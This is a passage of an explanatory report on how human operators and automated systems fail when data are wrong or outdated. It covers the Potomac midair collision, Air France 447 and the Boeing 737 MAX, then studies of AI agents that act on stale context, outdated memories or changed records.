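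The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory also simulated ACAS X, a newer family of collision avoidance systems that uses ADS-B as well as transponder replies. It ran each case at least 100 times with different errors in the surveillance data and counted near collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These are the reductions in risk compared with the equipment on board:

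| Equipment simulated | Reduction in the risk of a near collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS II in the airliner, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65 percent |
| ACAS Xa (the airplane version) in the airliner, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90 percent |
| ACAS Xr (the helicopter version, still in development) in the helicopter, with TCAS II in the airliner unchanged | More than 50 percent |

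The first row is the most revealing because it involves no new source of data. The existing system had enough information to prevent most of the simulated near collisions, but its designers had blocked it from giving instructions so close to the ground. With the present altitude limit, ACAS Xa would have warned the airliner's crew about 8 seconds earlier but would not have told them to climb or descend.

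The percentages are probably optimistic, since the simulated pilots obeyed every command within five seconds. A lower limit could also lead to more unnecessary commands during landing, when sudden maneuvers are risky. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study a lower limit before requiring one.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, which lists the investigation's 50 new recommendations, calls for ADS-B In with audible alerts on all civilian and military aircraft wherever the rules require ADS-B broadcasts. It also recommends that spoken traffic advisories give the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height, that the Army check at least once a year that its transponders are broadcasting correctly, and that Army manuals state how large the total altimeter error can be. In November 2024, two months before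 the accident, the FAA told the NTSB that existing ADS-B requirements were adequate. At the investigation's hearing in 2025, an FAA official supported requiring ADS-B In.

### The conflict alert

The tower's conflict alert gave the controller 26 seconds' warning. The system uses three algorithms, some of which predict where aircraft are going while others use their current positions. The controller hears the same sound and sees the same flashing letters whichever algorithm detects a problem, so a remote possibility of collision looks as urgent as an imminent one.

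Controllers at the airport heard these alerts often. In the half hour before the accident, an alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions, although some alerts lasted long enough to be heard in several. A 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, cited by the NTSB, examined 607 alerts at 22 facilities and found that when controllers acted on a conflict, they had usually done so before the alert. The NTSB reports that an estimated 81 to 87 percent of alerts are a nuisance, which may lead controllers to respond less urgently to the rest.

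This controller finished an exchange with another helicopter, then responded about six seconds after the alert began. The controller later said that PAT25 was "way closer" to the airliner than it should have been. The radar data, which did not depend on the instructor's eyesight, now conflicted with the report that the helicopter would stay clear. The controller handled this by asking the instructor again, and the second answer was based on the same mistaken belief as the first.

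The rules called for the controller to give both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and, if possible, an action to take at once. The NTSB concluded that such an alert to either crew could have let them avoid the collision. The crew would have had nearly 20 seconds to respond, whether or not the instructor had found the right light. The NTSB explains the controller's weaker response by noting that he was overloaded and that a short question takes less thought than a full alert. It recommends that the alerts controllers receive indicate how serious a conflict is. That would probably have sped up the controller's response, though it might not have changed what he said.

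### Causes that better data would not have removed

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, then lists the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings, followed by the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. The instructor's failure to see the airliner, the tower's workload and the altimeter error come later, but the NTSB counts them all as causes.

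The order seems right. A gap of 75 feet between an airliner and a helicopter is inadequate however accurate the instruments are. An accurate altimeter also would not have corrected some pilots' misunderstanding of the published altitude. Three from the Army battalion told investigators they thought staying at or below it would keep them clear of airplanes, but the FAA had not designed the routes to provide separation. The altitudes were labeled "maximum" in some places on the chart and "recommended" in others, with no warning that they did not provide separation.

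Better displays also would not have removed the tower's reasons for using visual separation, which kept traffic moving at an airport already short of space. Under the normal separation distances, controllers would often have had to hold helicopters back or send airliners around for another landing attempt.

One controller was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters. According to Homendy, there were 7 airplanes and 5 helicopters about 90 seconds before the collision, and 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier and had considered asking for help, but then one helicopter left. Enough staff were on duty to split the job. The supervisor, who had been in that position for more than two hours, later said the job didn't need to be split because the tower had only one helicopter at a time. That recollection was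 badly wrong, and better surveillance data would not have corrected it, because the tower's displays already showed the traffic.

The radio failures were partly a data problem, because the controller did not know that the helicopter's crew had missed the words "circling" and "pass behind," and the crew did not know what they had missed. The NTSB wants technology that warns people when two transmissions overlap. Such a warning could have prompted the controller to repeat the instruction to pass behind, with 17 seconds left before the collision. It would not have helped with "circling," which the crew missed because of poor reception. If both crews had used one frequency, the helicopter's crew could have heard the airliner's crew accept runway 33, but the frequency would have been busier and calls more likely to be blocked.

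Before the accident, the FAA's radar archive contained evidence of the danger, but the agency had not used it to count close encounters. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on this route and the adjoining one came within 1,000 feet of airplanes 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. A separate FAA program, designed to detect risky events automatically, flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff who reviewed them mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision.

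## How operators can notice that data are wrong

The most obvious way to catch bad data is to compare sources. The helicopter crew over the Potomac had a radar altimeter that contradicted their barometric altimeter, but apparently nobody compared the two. Comparison works only if the sources are unlikely to be wrong at the same time and someone knows what to do when they disagree.

### What a second source is worth

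Suppose two sources are each wrong in 1 case in 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together in 1 case in 10,000. If one fault causes all the errors in both, they are wrong together in 1 case in 100, and the second source adds only false reassurance.

Most real pairs of sources fall in between. In the table, every source has an assumed error rate of 1 percent, and the share of errors that come from a common fault varies.

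| Share of errors from a common fault | Two sources both wrong | Three sources all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One tenth | About 1 in 925 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Even a small fault shared by all the sources removes most of the benefit of adding another. If each source is wrong once in 100 cases and the shared fault causes a tenth of those errors, it makes every source wrong at the same time once in 1,000 cases, so a third source barely helps. Removing the shared fault would help far more than adding a fourth source.

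Two independent sources with these error rates disagree in nearly 2 percent of cases, and the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. A third source allows a majority vote, which many airliners use to choose between airspeed readings, but this works only if the majority is right.

### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 calculates its airspeed from air pressure. A forward-facing tube called a Pitot probe measures the pressure of the oncoming air, which rises as the aircraft flies faster. Three probes feed three separate computers. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the loss of Air France flight 447, the three systems "function independently of each other." The computers and probe heaters were independent, but all three probes were exposed to the same air.

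That night the aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising at 35,000 feet through storms over the Atlantic. Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe but can enter its opening. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them, they partly block the probe, and the measured pressure falls. Just after 02:10, all three speed readings dropped within about four seconds. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

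The A330's flight control computers normally use the middle of three airspeed readings. If one probe ices up and the readings are 275, 274 and 60 knots, the middle value is 274 and the failure does no harm. If two ice up and the readings are 275, 62 and 60, the middle value is 62, and the only correct reading looks like the faulty one. To guard against this, the computers also reject readings that differ too much and react if the middle value falls by more than 30 knots in a second.

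On flight 447, the software's checks detected the bad data. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The two copilots had to deal with the consequences while the captain was on a rest break.

The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and hit the sea a little over four minutes after the airspeed readings first failed, killing all 228 people aboard. BEA's simulation suggests that with no control inputs the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

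The speeds on both main displays were correct again by 02:10:46, five seconds before the stall warning that preceded the loss of control. But the crew had just seen the speeds drop suddenly and had little reason to trust them. The flight director, a pair of bars that guides the pilot's steering, also disappeared and came back. From 02:10:47, following the bars meant climbing at 1,400 feet per minute, though the aircraft was about to stall.

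The stall warning was misleading too. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the software treats readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid and silences the warning. This prevents false alarms, but the warning could also stop while the aircraft was deeply stalled. Pilots could easily take the silence to mean that nothing was wrong, as operators could in FirstEnergy's control room.

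Other values in the cockpit could have exposed the fault. BEA gives an example of an A330 flying into a 30-knot headwind when ice blocks a probe:

| Displayed or calculated value | Correct | With a blocked probe |
|---|---|---|
| Indicated airspeed (knots) | 272 | 97 |
| True airspeed (knots) | 461 | 182 |
| Altitude (feet) | 35,000 | About 34,700 |
| Wind (knots) | 30, headwind | 249, tailwind |

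The altitude changes because the computer uses the speed to correct its pressure measurement, so one blocked probe makes two instruments wrong. The wind is the difference between the true airspeed and the ground speed, which comes from an inertial unit that doesn't use the probes and is 431 knots in both cases. A headwind that turns into a 249-knot tailwind within seconds is far more likely to be a measurement error than weather. Like the residuals on a power grid, the implausible wind shows that something in the calculation is wrong.

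Few pilots would work this out during an emergency. The simpler emergency procedure was to set a known nose angle and engine thrust, which together keep the aircraft within safe limits. Neither setting depends on the Pitot probes, so the procedure replaces a failed measurement with an independent one.

BEA studied 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on similar aircraft. None of the recordings or crew accounts showed a crew applying that procedure, and four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. In two cases, the crew switched the autopilot back on when two speeds agreed but were both wrong. All 13 aircraft still stayed within their safe limits, so the bad data that started the accident can't fully explain it. BEA's list of causes includes the control inputs and the crew's failure to recognize the stall.

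The legal dispute over responsibility continues. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that a French appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter on May 21, 2026. A lower court had cleared them in 2023, and both have repeatedly denied the charges.

### Tracing advice back to its data

Comparing sources is harder when operators see only a recommendation based on one of them. An experiment at Delft University of Technology tested whether a display could help people trace bad advice back to a bad position report.

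Participants saw aircraft on a screen at their radar positions. Selecting an aircraft opened a circular diagram of the headings and speeds available to it. Triangular conflict zones marked the combinations that would bring it too close to another aircraft, so any combination outside them was supposed to be safe. But the triangles came from ADS-B data. If an aircraft's ADS-B position lagged behind its radar position, its triangle shifted, and an unsafe combination could appear safe.

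The 16 participants were students and staff who knew the diagram and the basics of air traffic control but had never worked as controllers. Eight of them could click on a triangle to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. The other eight had to match triangles to aircraft by eye.

An automated system offered advice, such as a new heading for an aircraft, and carried it out after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. Each participant completed four measured runs, two in orderly traffic and two in complex traffic. The simulation ran at three times normal speed, with about 11 aircraft at once. In one run of each pair, an aircraft's ADS-B position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if the participant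 identified the affected aircraft and described the lag.

In complex traffic, the group with the links made significantly more correct diagnoses. It also rejected more of the wrong advice, but that difference was not statistically significant, and both groups accepted much of the wrong advice. Only three of the 16 participants rejected all or nearly all of it. Two of them had used the links in the way the researchers considered most efficient, starting from the triangles near the advised course.

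Some participants diagnosed the fault but did not reject the system's advice. Participants could steer an aircraft only after the system had offered advice about it, so many accepted the advice to gain control and then gave their own instructions. The accept button was also above the reject button. Others noticed a problem but mistook the lag for a sideways error, so the advice seemed inefficient but safe. The researchers conclude that accepting or rejecting advice was a poor measure of whether someone had detected the fault.

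They also point to the small sample, the large differences between participants, and the scripted advice, which may not have matched how a participant preferred to solve the problem. The links did not save time either. When traffic was orderly and there was a fault, the group with links took longer to respond and opened more diagrams.

Even the positive result is weak evidence. Its p-value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers tested many measures, so chance could easily have produced one such result. Participants also knew that position errors might occur and had seen two in training, a warning that a working controller wouldn't have.

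In a study of power plant displays by Catherine Burns (2000), the display that combined related values most closely led to the fastest and most accurate diagnosis, but a less integrated display led to the fastest detection. Detecting a problem and diagnosing it may therefore require different displays.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a similar approach with two automated controllers, Hawk and Falcon, in a simulated sector. The display marks the aircraft that each one treats as relevant to its decision. Human controllers who watched Hawk concluded that it was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another. The aircraft behind was only 12 knots faster, so it would take five minutes to gain one nautical mile. The marks helped them explain Hawk's behavior, but the sessions did not measure how many errors they would have missed without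 the marks.

### False alarms from mismatched sources

Combining sources can create errors that neither source has alone. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li examined short-term conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are about to come too close. One system covering upper airspace in West Africa produced 315 alerts between January and November 2023. Three controllers reviewed them and judged 313 to be false (99.4 percent, which the paper misstates as 99.9 percent).

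In 229 cases, the software failed to merge a single aircraft's radar and ADS-B positions, treated them as two aircraft and warned of a conflict between them. Another 29 alerts came from false positions near each other, with no aircraft in conflict. The other 57 involved two aircraft, but 55 of those pairs had enough separation. Diack and colleagues trace these 55 mainly to controllers who closed an aircraft's electronic flight record shortly before it left their airspace.

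Merging ADS-B and radar positions is difficult because ADS-B positions arrive much more often. If the software doesn't correct for the aircraft's movement between measurements, the positions will appear to conflict even when both sensors are accurate.

Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. About 73 percent said that the false alerts increased their workload, and 38 percent said that their situation awareness suffered. 73 percent said they usually analyzed an alert before acknowledging it, and 27 percent said they simply suppressed it. These figures are all self-reported. Suppressing the alerts is understandable when false ones outnumber real ones by more than 150 to 1, but it is dangerous because the two real alerts gave the same warning as the false ones. None of the 315 alerts was followed by an incident, perhaps because controllers had other, more reliable alerts with a longer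 look-ahead time.

Better software would remove most of these false alerts, but any check for a rare fault tends to produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one reading in 10,000 is wrong, and a check flags 99 percent of the wrong readings and 1 percent of the correct ones. In a million readings, it will flag 99 of the 100 wrong ones and 9,999 correct ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Allowing a larger difference before the alarm sounds would reduce false alarms, but the check would miss more small errors.

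People can handle conflicting data better when they understand why the sources differ. Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005), in *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*, gave 15 two-pilot crews a simulated flight with images from onboard weather radar and from the ground-based NEXRAD network. When the images differed, the crews trusted the onboard radar more but used NEXRAD for additional weather information. They often chose to fly around the weather, which is safer but uses more time and fuel.

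It makes sense for pilots to trust the onboard radar more than NEXRAD, since its image is nearly current. But Bliss and colleagues warn that pilots may assume everything on a combined display is equally recent. A label showing the age of each source's data would help if it counted from the time of observation, which the NEXRAD age indicator does not do.

### Showing confidence, source and intention

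An operator who knows only that a system is right 90 percent of the time can't tell whether it is right in a particular case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a continually updated display of a system's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with software that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the software's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence at each moment.

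The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the software's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for opposite responses, so a pilot who has chosen the wrong one must switch quickly.

Three years later, *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, by Spain and Bliss, reported a drawback. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether a target was present. A detection aid displayed its confidence as 75, 50 or 25 percent, and these figures matched how often a target was present. The table gives the averages for clear images, with 24 images at each confidence level.

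| Confidence shown | Images with a target | "Target" answers | False alarms among images without a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 18 | 18.4 | 63 percent |
| 50 percent | 12 | 12.5 | 40 percent |
| 25 percent | 6 | 8.2 | 26 percent |

Without the aid, participants gave false alarms for 36 percent of the clear images that had no target. The false alarm rate was much higher when the aid's confidence was high. Some increase is reasonable, since someone who is unsure should answer "target" more often when most images contain one. But the averages imply that participants were right about 70 percent of the time at the highest confidence level, when answering "target" to every image would have made them right 75 percent of the time. The confidence level affected how often participants agreed with the aid, but they didn't use it very well.

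The way the researchers described the aid also affected how many targets participants reported. When the images were poor and the aid showed both groups 75 percent confidence, participants who believed it was an advanced system reported 20.3 targets on average, compared with 17.8 for those who believed it was obsolete.

The pilots could see how the aircraft responded to their first decision and correct a mistake, while the students saw an image for one second and then had to choose. That may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, though the tasks and participants also differed. Showing a confidence level probably helps most when the operator has other evidence to check it against.

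A constant display also takes up attention. Okamura and Yamada (2020) instead gave people a cue only when they seemed to rely on a system too much or too little. These people adjusted their trust better than those who received no cues.

Displays can also show an aircraft's target altitude or heading. Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues (2000), in *Situation awareness in air traffic control*, added a window to the radar screen that showed these targets for each aircraft that was turning, climbing or descending. In real use, the aircraft's own computer would supply the targets. The window improved some measures of controllers' performance and situation awareness, and the researchers suggested integrating it more closely with the radar display. A controller who sees an unexpected target altitude could catch a misunderstanding before the aircraft reaches the wrong height.

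Operators don't always ask to see where data come from. In *Presenting ADS-B Labels in a Conventional and in a Remote Virtual Tower*, Jakobi, Schön and colleagues (2026) tested labels that float over aircraft in a controller's view of a small German airport. In a remote tower, that view comes from cameras. Participants in the study watched recorded traffic through a virtual reality headset. The labels used only ADS-B, so an aircraft without a working transmitter had no label.

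Of the ten participants, five controllers and five flight information officers, nine strongly agreed and one agreed that they wanted the labels even though they might overlook an unlabeled aircraft. The median rating for having a good overview of the traffic rose from 2 to 5 on a five-point scale. Some participants worried about clutter in heavy traffic, or about misunderstanding the situation because of missing labels. But only two or three of the ten, depending on the phase of flight, wanted the label to show the source of the signal.

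These ratings are opinions from people who watched traffic but did not control it. Jakobi and colleagues did not measure whether participants noticed unlabeled aircraft, which may be easier to miss on a screen full of useful labels. The higher ratings could hide that problem.

### Relying on a source as much as it deserves

Calibrated reliance means relying on a source as much as its actual reliability warrants. Operators who rely on a source too little waste time checking good data or ignore valid warnings, while those who rely on it too much stop checking it, which researchers call complacency.

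In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its GPS antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, so the receiver had started estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The receiver's display showed this only in small letters. The autopilot and the map display used this estimated position, so the ship always appeared to be on its route. The officers could have discovered the failure by comparing the GPS position with the one from Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, but they regarded Loran-C as a backup to use if GPS failed.

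A long record of good performance encourages complacency. In a laboratory experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people who were also doing other tasks missed many more failures of an automated system when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When they had only the system to watch, they detected failures well in either case. Complacency therefore seems to have more to do with how people divide their attention than with laziness. Neville Moray later argued that operators are complacent only if they check less often than they should, given how likely a failure is and how serious it would be. Under that definition, missing a rare fault isn't proof of complacency, because even a sensible schedule of checks will miss some.

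Frequent false alarms make operators trust alerts less, though perhaps the effect is smaller than people assume. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analyzed 495 conflict alerts from five U.S. en route centers and judged 45 percent of them false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored real ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the alert. Because controllers who can see the traffic can check an alert against it, a false alarm rate near 50 percent may be tolerable, but a rate of 99 percent probably is not.

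A pilot flying in cloud has fewer ways to check a warning. BEA compared 17 incidents similar to Air France 447 and found that crews noticed the stall warning, but many thought it didn't fit the situation. A louder warning would not help crews who hear it but don't believe it. BEA also cites research showing that people under a heavy workload tend to favor what they see over what they hear when the two conflict.

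Operators can calibrate their trust in imperfect tools. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, describes controllers who work safely with such tools. They know when a tool tends to be wrong and how to work around it, partly from daily experience and partly from colleagues. This knowledge is more useful than a single reliability figure, but it depends on encountering failures often enough to learn from them. Operators need some other preparation for new or very rare failures.

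### Practicing on false data

Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, tried to provide that preparation for attacks on ADS-B. Eight experienced Swedish controllers worked with simulated traffic in which an aircraft might freeze for several seconds, broadcast a false altitude or speed, or appear twice with the same identity. Other aircraft ignored instructions, changed heading without permission or sent a false transponder code. These simulated attacks were aimed at the controllers, whereas most GNSS spoofing affects airliners that are not its intended targets.

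After a practice run, the controllers received a short briefing and completed a 25-minute test. They then watched an animated explanation of the attacks and took a second test. They gained points for identifying an attack quickly and lost points for a wrong answer or for not answering within eight minutes. Seven of the eight controllers did better the second time, and the average score improved from −391 to −199, but nobody scored above zero in either test.

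The study had no control group, so practice alone may explain the improvement, as Hagl and colleagues acknowledge. The attacks were also random, so the two tests may not have been equally hard.

The controllers rated their situation awareness at a little over 4 out of 6 in both tests, despite the negative scores. They were more realistic when asked how confident they were of having identified the malicious aircraft, averaging 1.0 in the first test and 1.9 in the second on a scale from 0 to 4. An operator may know that they are bad at spotting false data and still feel that they have a good picture of the traffic.

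Some of the difficulty came from the simulator, which replaced radio calls with typed commands. One controller said that the equipment at work lets controllers tell a pilot's error from an attack. Another pointed out that such attacks almost never happen, so it is hard to stay alert for them. In the simulator, each aircraft had a 30 to 40 percent chance of being attacked.

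## Automated systems and AI agents that act on a wrong or outdated state

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other after each plane's software acted on a false reading from a single sensor. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

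The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, so the nose tended to rise when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. With the autopilot off and the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. A sensor on each side of the nose measured the wings' angle to the air, but MCAS used only one sensor on any given flight.

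On flight 610 the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had installed it the day before, and Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain corrected this with a switch on the control column, but the reading was still high, so MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less, and the aircraft dived.

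The crew saw little that pointed to MCAS. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The computers use the angle reading to correct both. Another message should have shown that the angle sensors' readings differed, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

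Another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before. With a third pilot in the cockpit to help, they cut power to the stabilizer motor and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabilizer by hand.

On flight 302, the left reading jumped to about 75 degrees soon after takeoff, while the right one was about 15. The crew cut power to the motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

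An airliner climbing away from a runway can't have an angle of attack of 75 degrees, so a simple range check would have caught that error. The Lion Air reading was less extreme, and the surest way to detect the error was to compare the reading with the other sensor's.

The redesigned MCAS, which U.S. regulators approved in November 2020, compares readings from the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by too much (Boeing gave a limit of 5.5 degrees), MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. It can also act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. The message that tells pilots the sensors disagree now works on every MAX, and pilots train for these failures in a simulator.

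Switching MCAS off when the sensors disagree is reasonable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. European regulators still wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data, and Boeing agreed to develop one that calculates the angle from other measurements.

### Misreading an input and having no way to doubt it

MCAS received a false high angle of attack and responded as its designers intended. This differs from a perception error, in which the input contains the correct information but the system processes it incorrectly, as when a car's software misses a pedestrian who is plainly visible to its camera. Better recognition would help the car but not MCAS, which needed a second source, a rule for comparing the two, and a safe response if they disagreed. The computers on Air France 447 did compare their sources, but when the sources disagreed, they handed control to a startled crew, which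 proved unsafe.

An AI agent is usually better placed than the original MCAS because it can reread a file it has already read. But it can struggle to judge when to reread, because its copy does not change when the file does.

### How an agent holds its picture of the world

A language model has no continuous view of the files or databases it works on. Before each step, the software that runs the agent sends the model a text, called the context, that contains its instructions, the actions it has taken so far and what each tool returned. Tool results normally stay in the context unchanged.

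Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of an agent that looks after an online shop. The agent reads a settings file in which orders of 100 or more get free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent says no because its context still contains the old threshold of 100.

Under one definition, an observation is stale if it remains in the agent's context but differs from what the same tool would return now. An agent deciding whether to use the tool again can't apply this definition, because doing so requires using the tool. The age of the data shows only how likely it is to have changed.

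An agent's context records its own actions but, like a predictor display, leaves out anyone else's. Even when the context contains everything needed, the model has to work out the present state from it. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two small models a task in which messages announced that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether it was now on or off. A lock that starts on and is switched three times is off, but the text still contains the word "on". The models issued fewer forbidden commands when they reasoned in writing just before acting. Without that reasoning, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, gave answers that favored the outdated value.

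Liu and colleagues tested how well agents recover from a stale result. In each of 40 tasks, they planted a false fact in a file, let the agent read it and then immediately restored the correct one. With no such change, all three models answered every question correctly. The table shows how many they got right when the file changed:

| Help the agent received | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
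|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A tool showing the old and new text, which it had to use before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Software that corrected or removed the old text in the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice helped mainly when it led the agent to reread a file. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 tasks where it did so, but in only 6 of the other 22. The correcting software did best and used 46 percent less text than the comparison tool. But this version detects only changes made through one editing tool, and it doesn't revise plans or summaries the agent has already based on the old text. The scores with no help may also be inflated, because the questions come from a public collection and the models could have learned some answers in training.

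### Deciding when to look again

An agent that reread everything before every step would be slow and expensive. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) compares agents' decisions about when to repeat a lookup with people's. Its dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules, which seldom change, to stock prices, which change every second. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result could answer.

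The researchers made three versions of each of 1,864 conversations, with different gaps before the last question. The gaps were around three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing subjects, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for the fastest. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or use its tool again. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly favored one choice.

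An agent's score is the average of how often it looked again when people thought it should and how often it answered directly when people preferred that. An agent that always looks again would get 100 percent on the first and zero on the second, so it would score 50 percent, the same as guessing.

None of the 18 models scored above 65 percent, even with a time stamp on every message. Without time stamps, the best scored just over 55 percent. The time stamps made most models use their tools more often, including when people saw no need. The models also checked again more often in longer conversations, even when about the same amount of time had passed, so they may have been roughly judging elapsed time by the number of messages.

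A general reminder that time was passing did little. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but not most of the other models. The researchers got better results by training five small open models on people's choices in 50 of the scenarios. All five then matched people's choices much more closely in the 26 scenarios not used in training.

The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher. The scores also measure agreement with people's preferences, and the judges could not know whether the information had changed.

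Newer models can check the time and still fail to use it in their answers. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested five models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. In one conversation, a user books a medical check-up for May 6, then returns on June 5 and asks how to plan the evening. The models reliably looked up the date, and some noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but many answers still included advice to prepare for it.

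Stating that the date had passed removed this error completely. In TicToc, stating how much time had passed improved scores by at most 4 points. The two results are compatible, because a model told that "thirty days have passed" must still work out that the appointment date has passed. Models that avoided the error often made a different one by assuming that the user had attended the check-up, which nothing in the record showed.

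### Memories that no longer hold

Many assistants also keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these assistants recognize that a note is no longer valid when nobody says so directly. For example, a user might mention cycling to work every day and, months later, mention a broken leg. The test has 400 such scenarios with three questions each, most of them placed within long histories of unrelated conversation.

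In half of the scenarios the new information concerns the same fact as the old, such as the city where the user lives. In the other half it concerns a different fact that affects the old one, as the broken leg does. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2 percent overall:

| What the question tests | Example | Same fact | Related fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing that the note is outdated | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
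| Rejecting a false assumption | The user cycles daily, so what maintenance does the bike need? | 30% | 14% |
| Acting on the change unprompted | How should I get to work this week? | 71% | 55% |

Gemini usually identified a note as outdated when asked about the note itself, but when a question assumed the note was still correct, it often answered on that assumption. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 percent overall. Both models date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

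Memory systems often failed even when they found the new information. LightMem retrieved it for 77.5 percent of the questions with a false assumption, but still answered 99 percent of those wrongly. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that selects which old notes to retire as soon as new information arrives. It raised the score of an older model, GPT-4o mini, from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. Most of the prototype's advantage over Gemini came from rejecting false assumptions, and it did worse than Gemini at acting on changes unprompted.

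In some of the scenarios, the expected inference is bolder than a careful assistant should make. In one, a user who lived in Portland mentions finding a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user has moved, though the user could be on vacation.

### Plans that events have overtaken

The user in these scenarios mentions the new circumstances, but a record in a shared database can change without any announcement. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated workplace in which a record changes just after the agent has read it.

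In one task, the agent books a clinic session whose location changes before the agent confirms the booking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. With a reminder to verify the details and a link to the record, it succeeded in 2 of 16 and followed the link only once. When the page displayed the current location, it succeeded in 15 of 16. In three control runs, an unrelated session changed instead, and the agent succeeded in all three.

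In the other task, the agent approves insurance claims. The correct payment is the claim minus the deductible, up to the policy's limit. For a claim of $1,000 with a deductible of $100, an agent that relies on an earlier limit of $800 will approve $800, even if the limit has since dropped to $600. Opus 5 looked up the policy again without a reminder and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got only one right, but got nine right when the approval page showed the current policy. The same change raised Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from none to five, though that difference could be chance in so small a sample.

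The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions mentioned nothing equivalent. That may explain why Opus 5 checked in the insurance task but not in the clinic task, but Sonnet 5 had the same insurance instructions and seldom checked unless the policy appeared on the page. At least in these two tasks, displaying the current value at the moment of decision looks much more dependable than a reminder.

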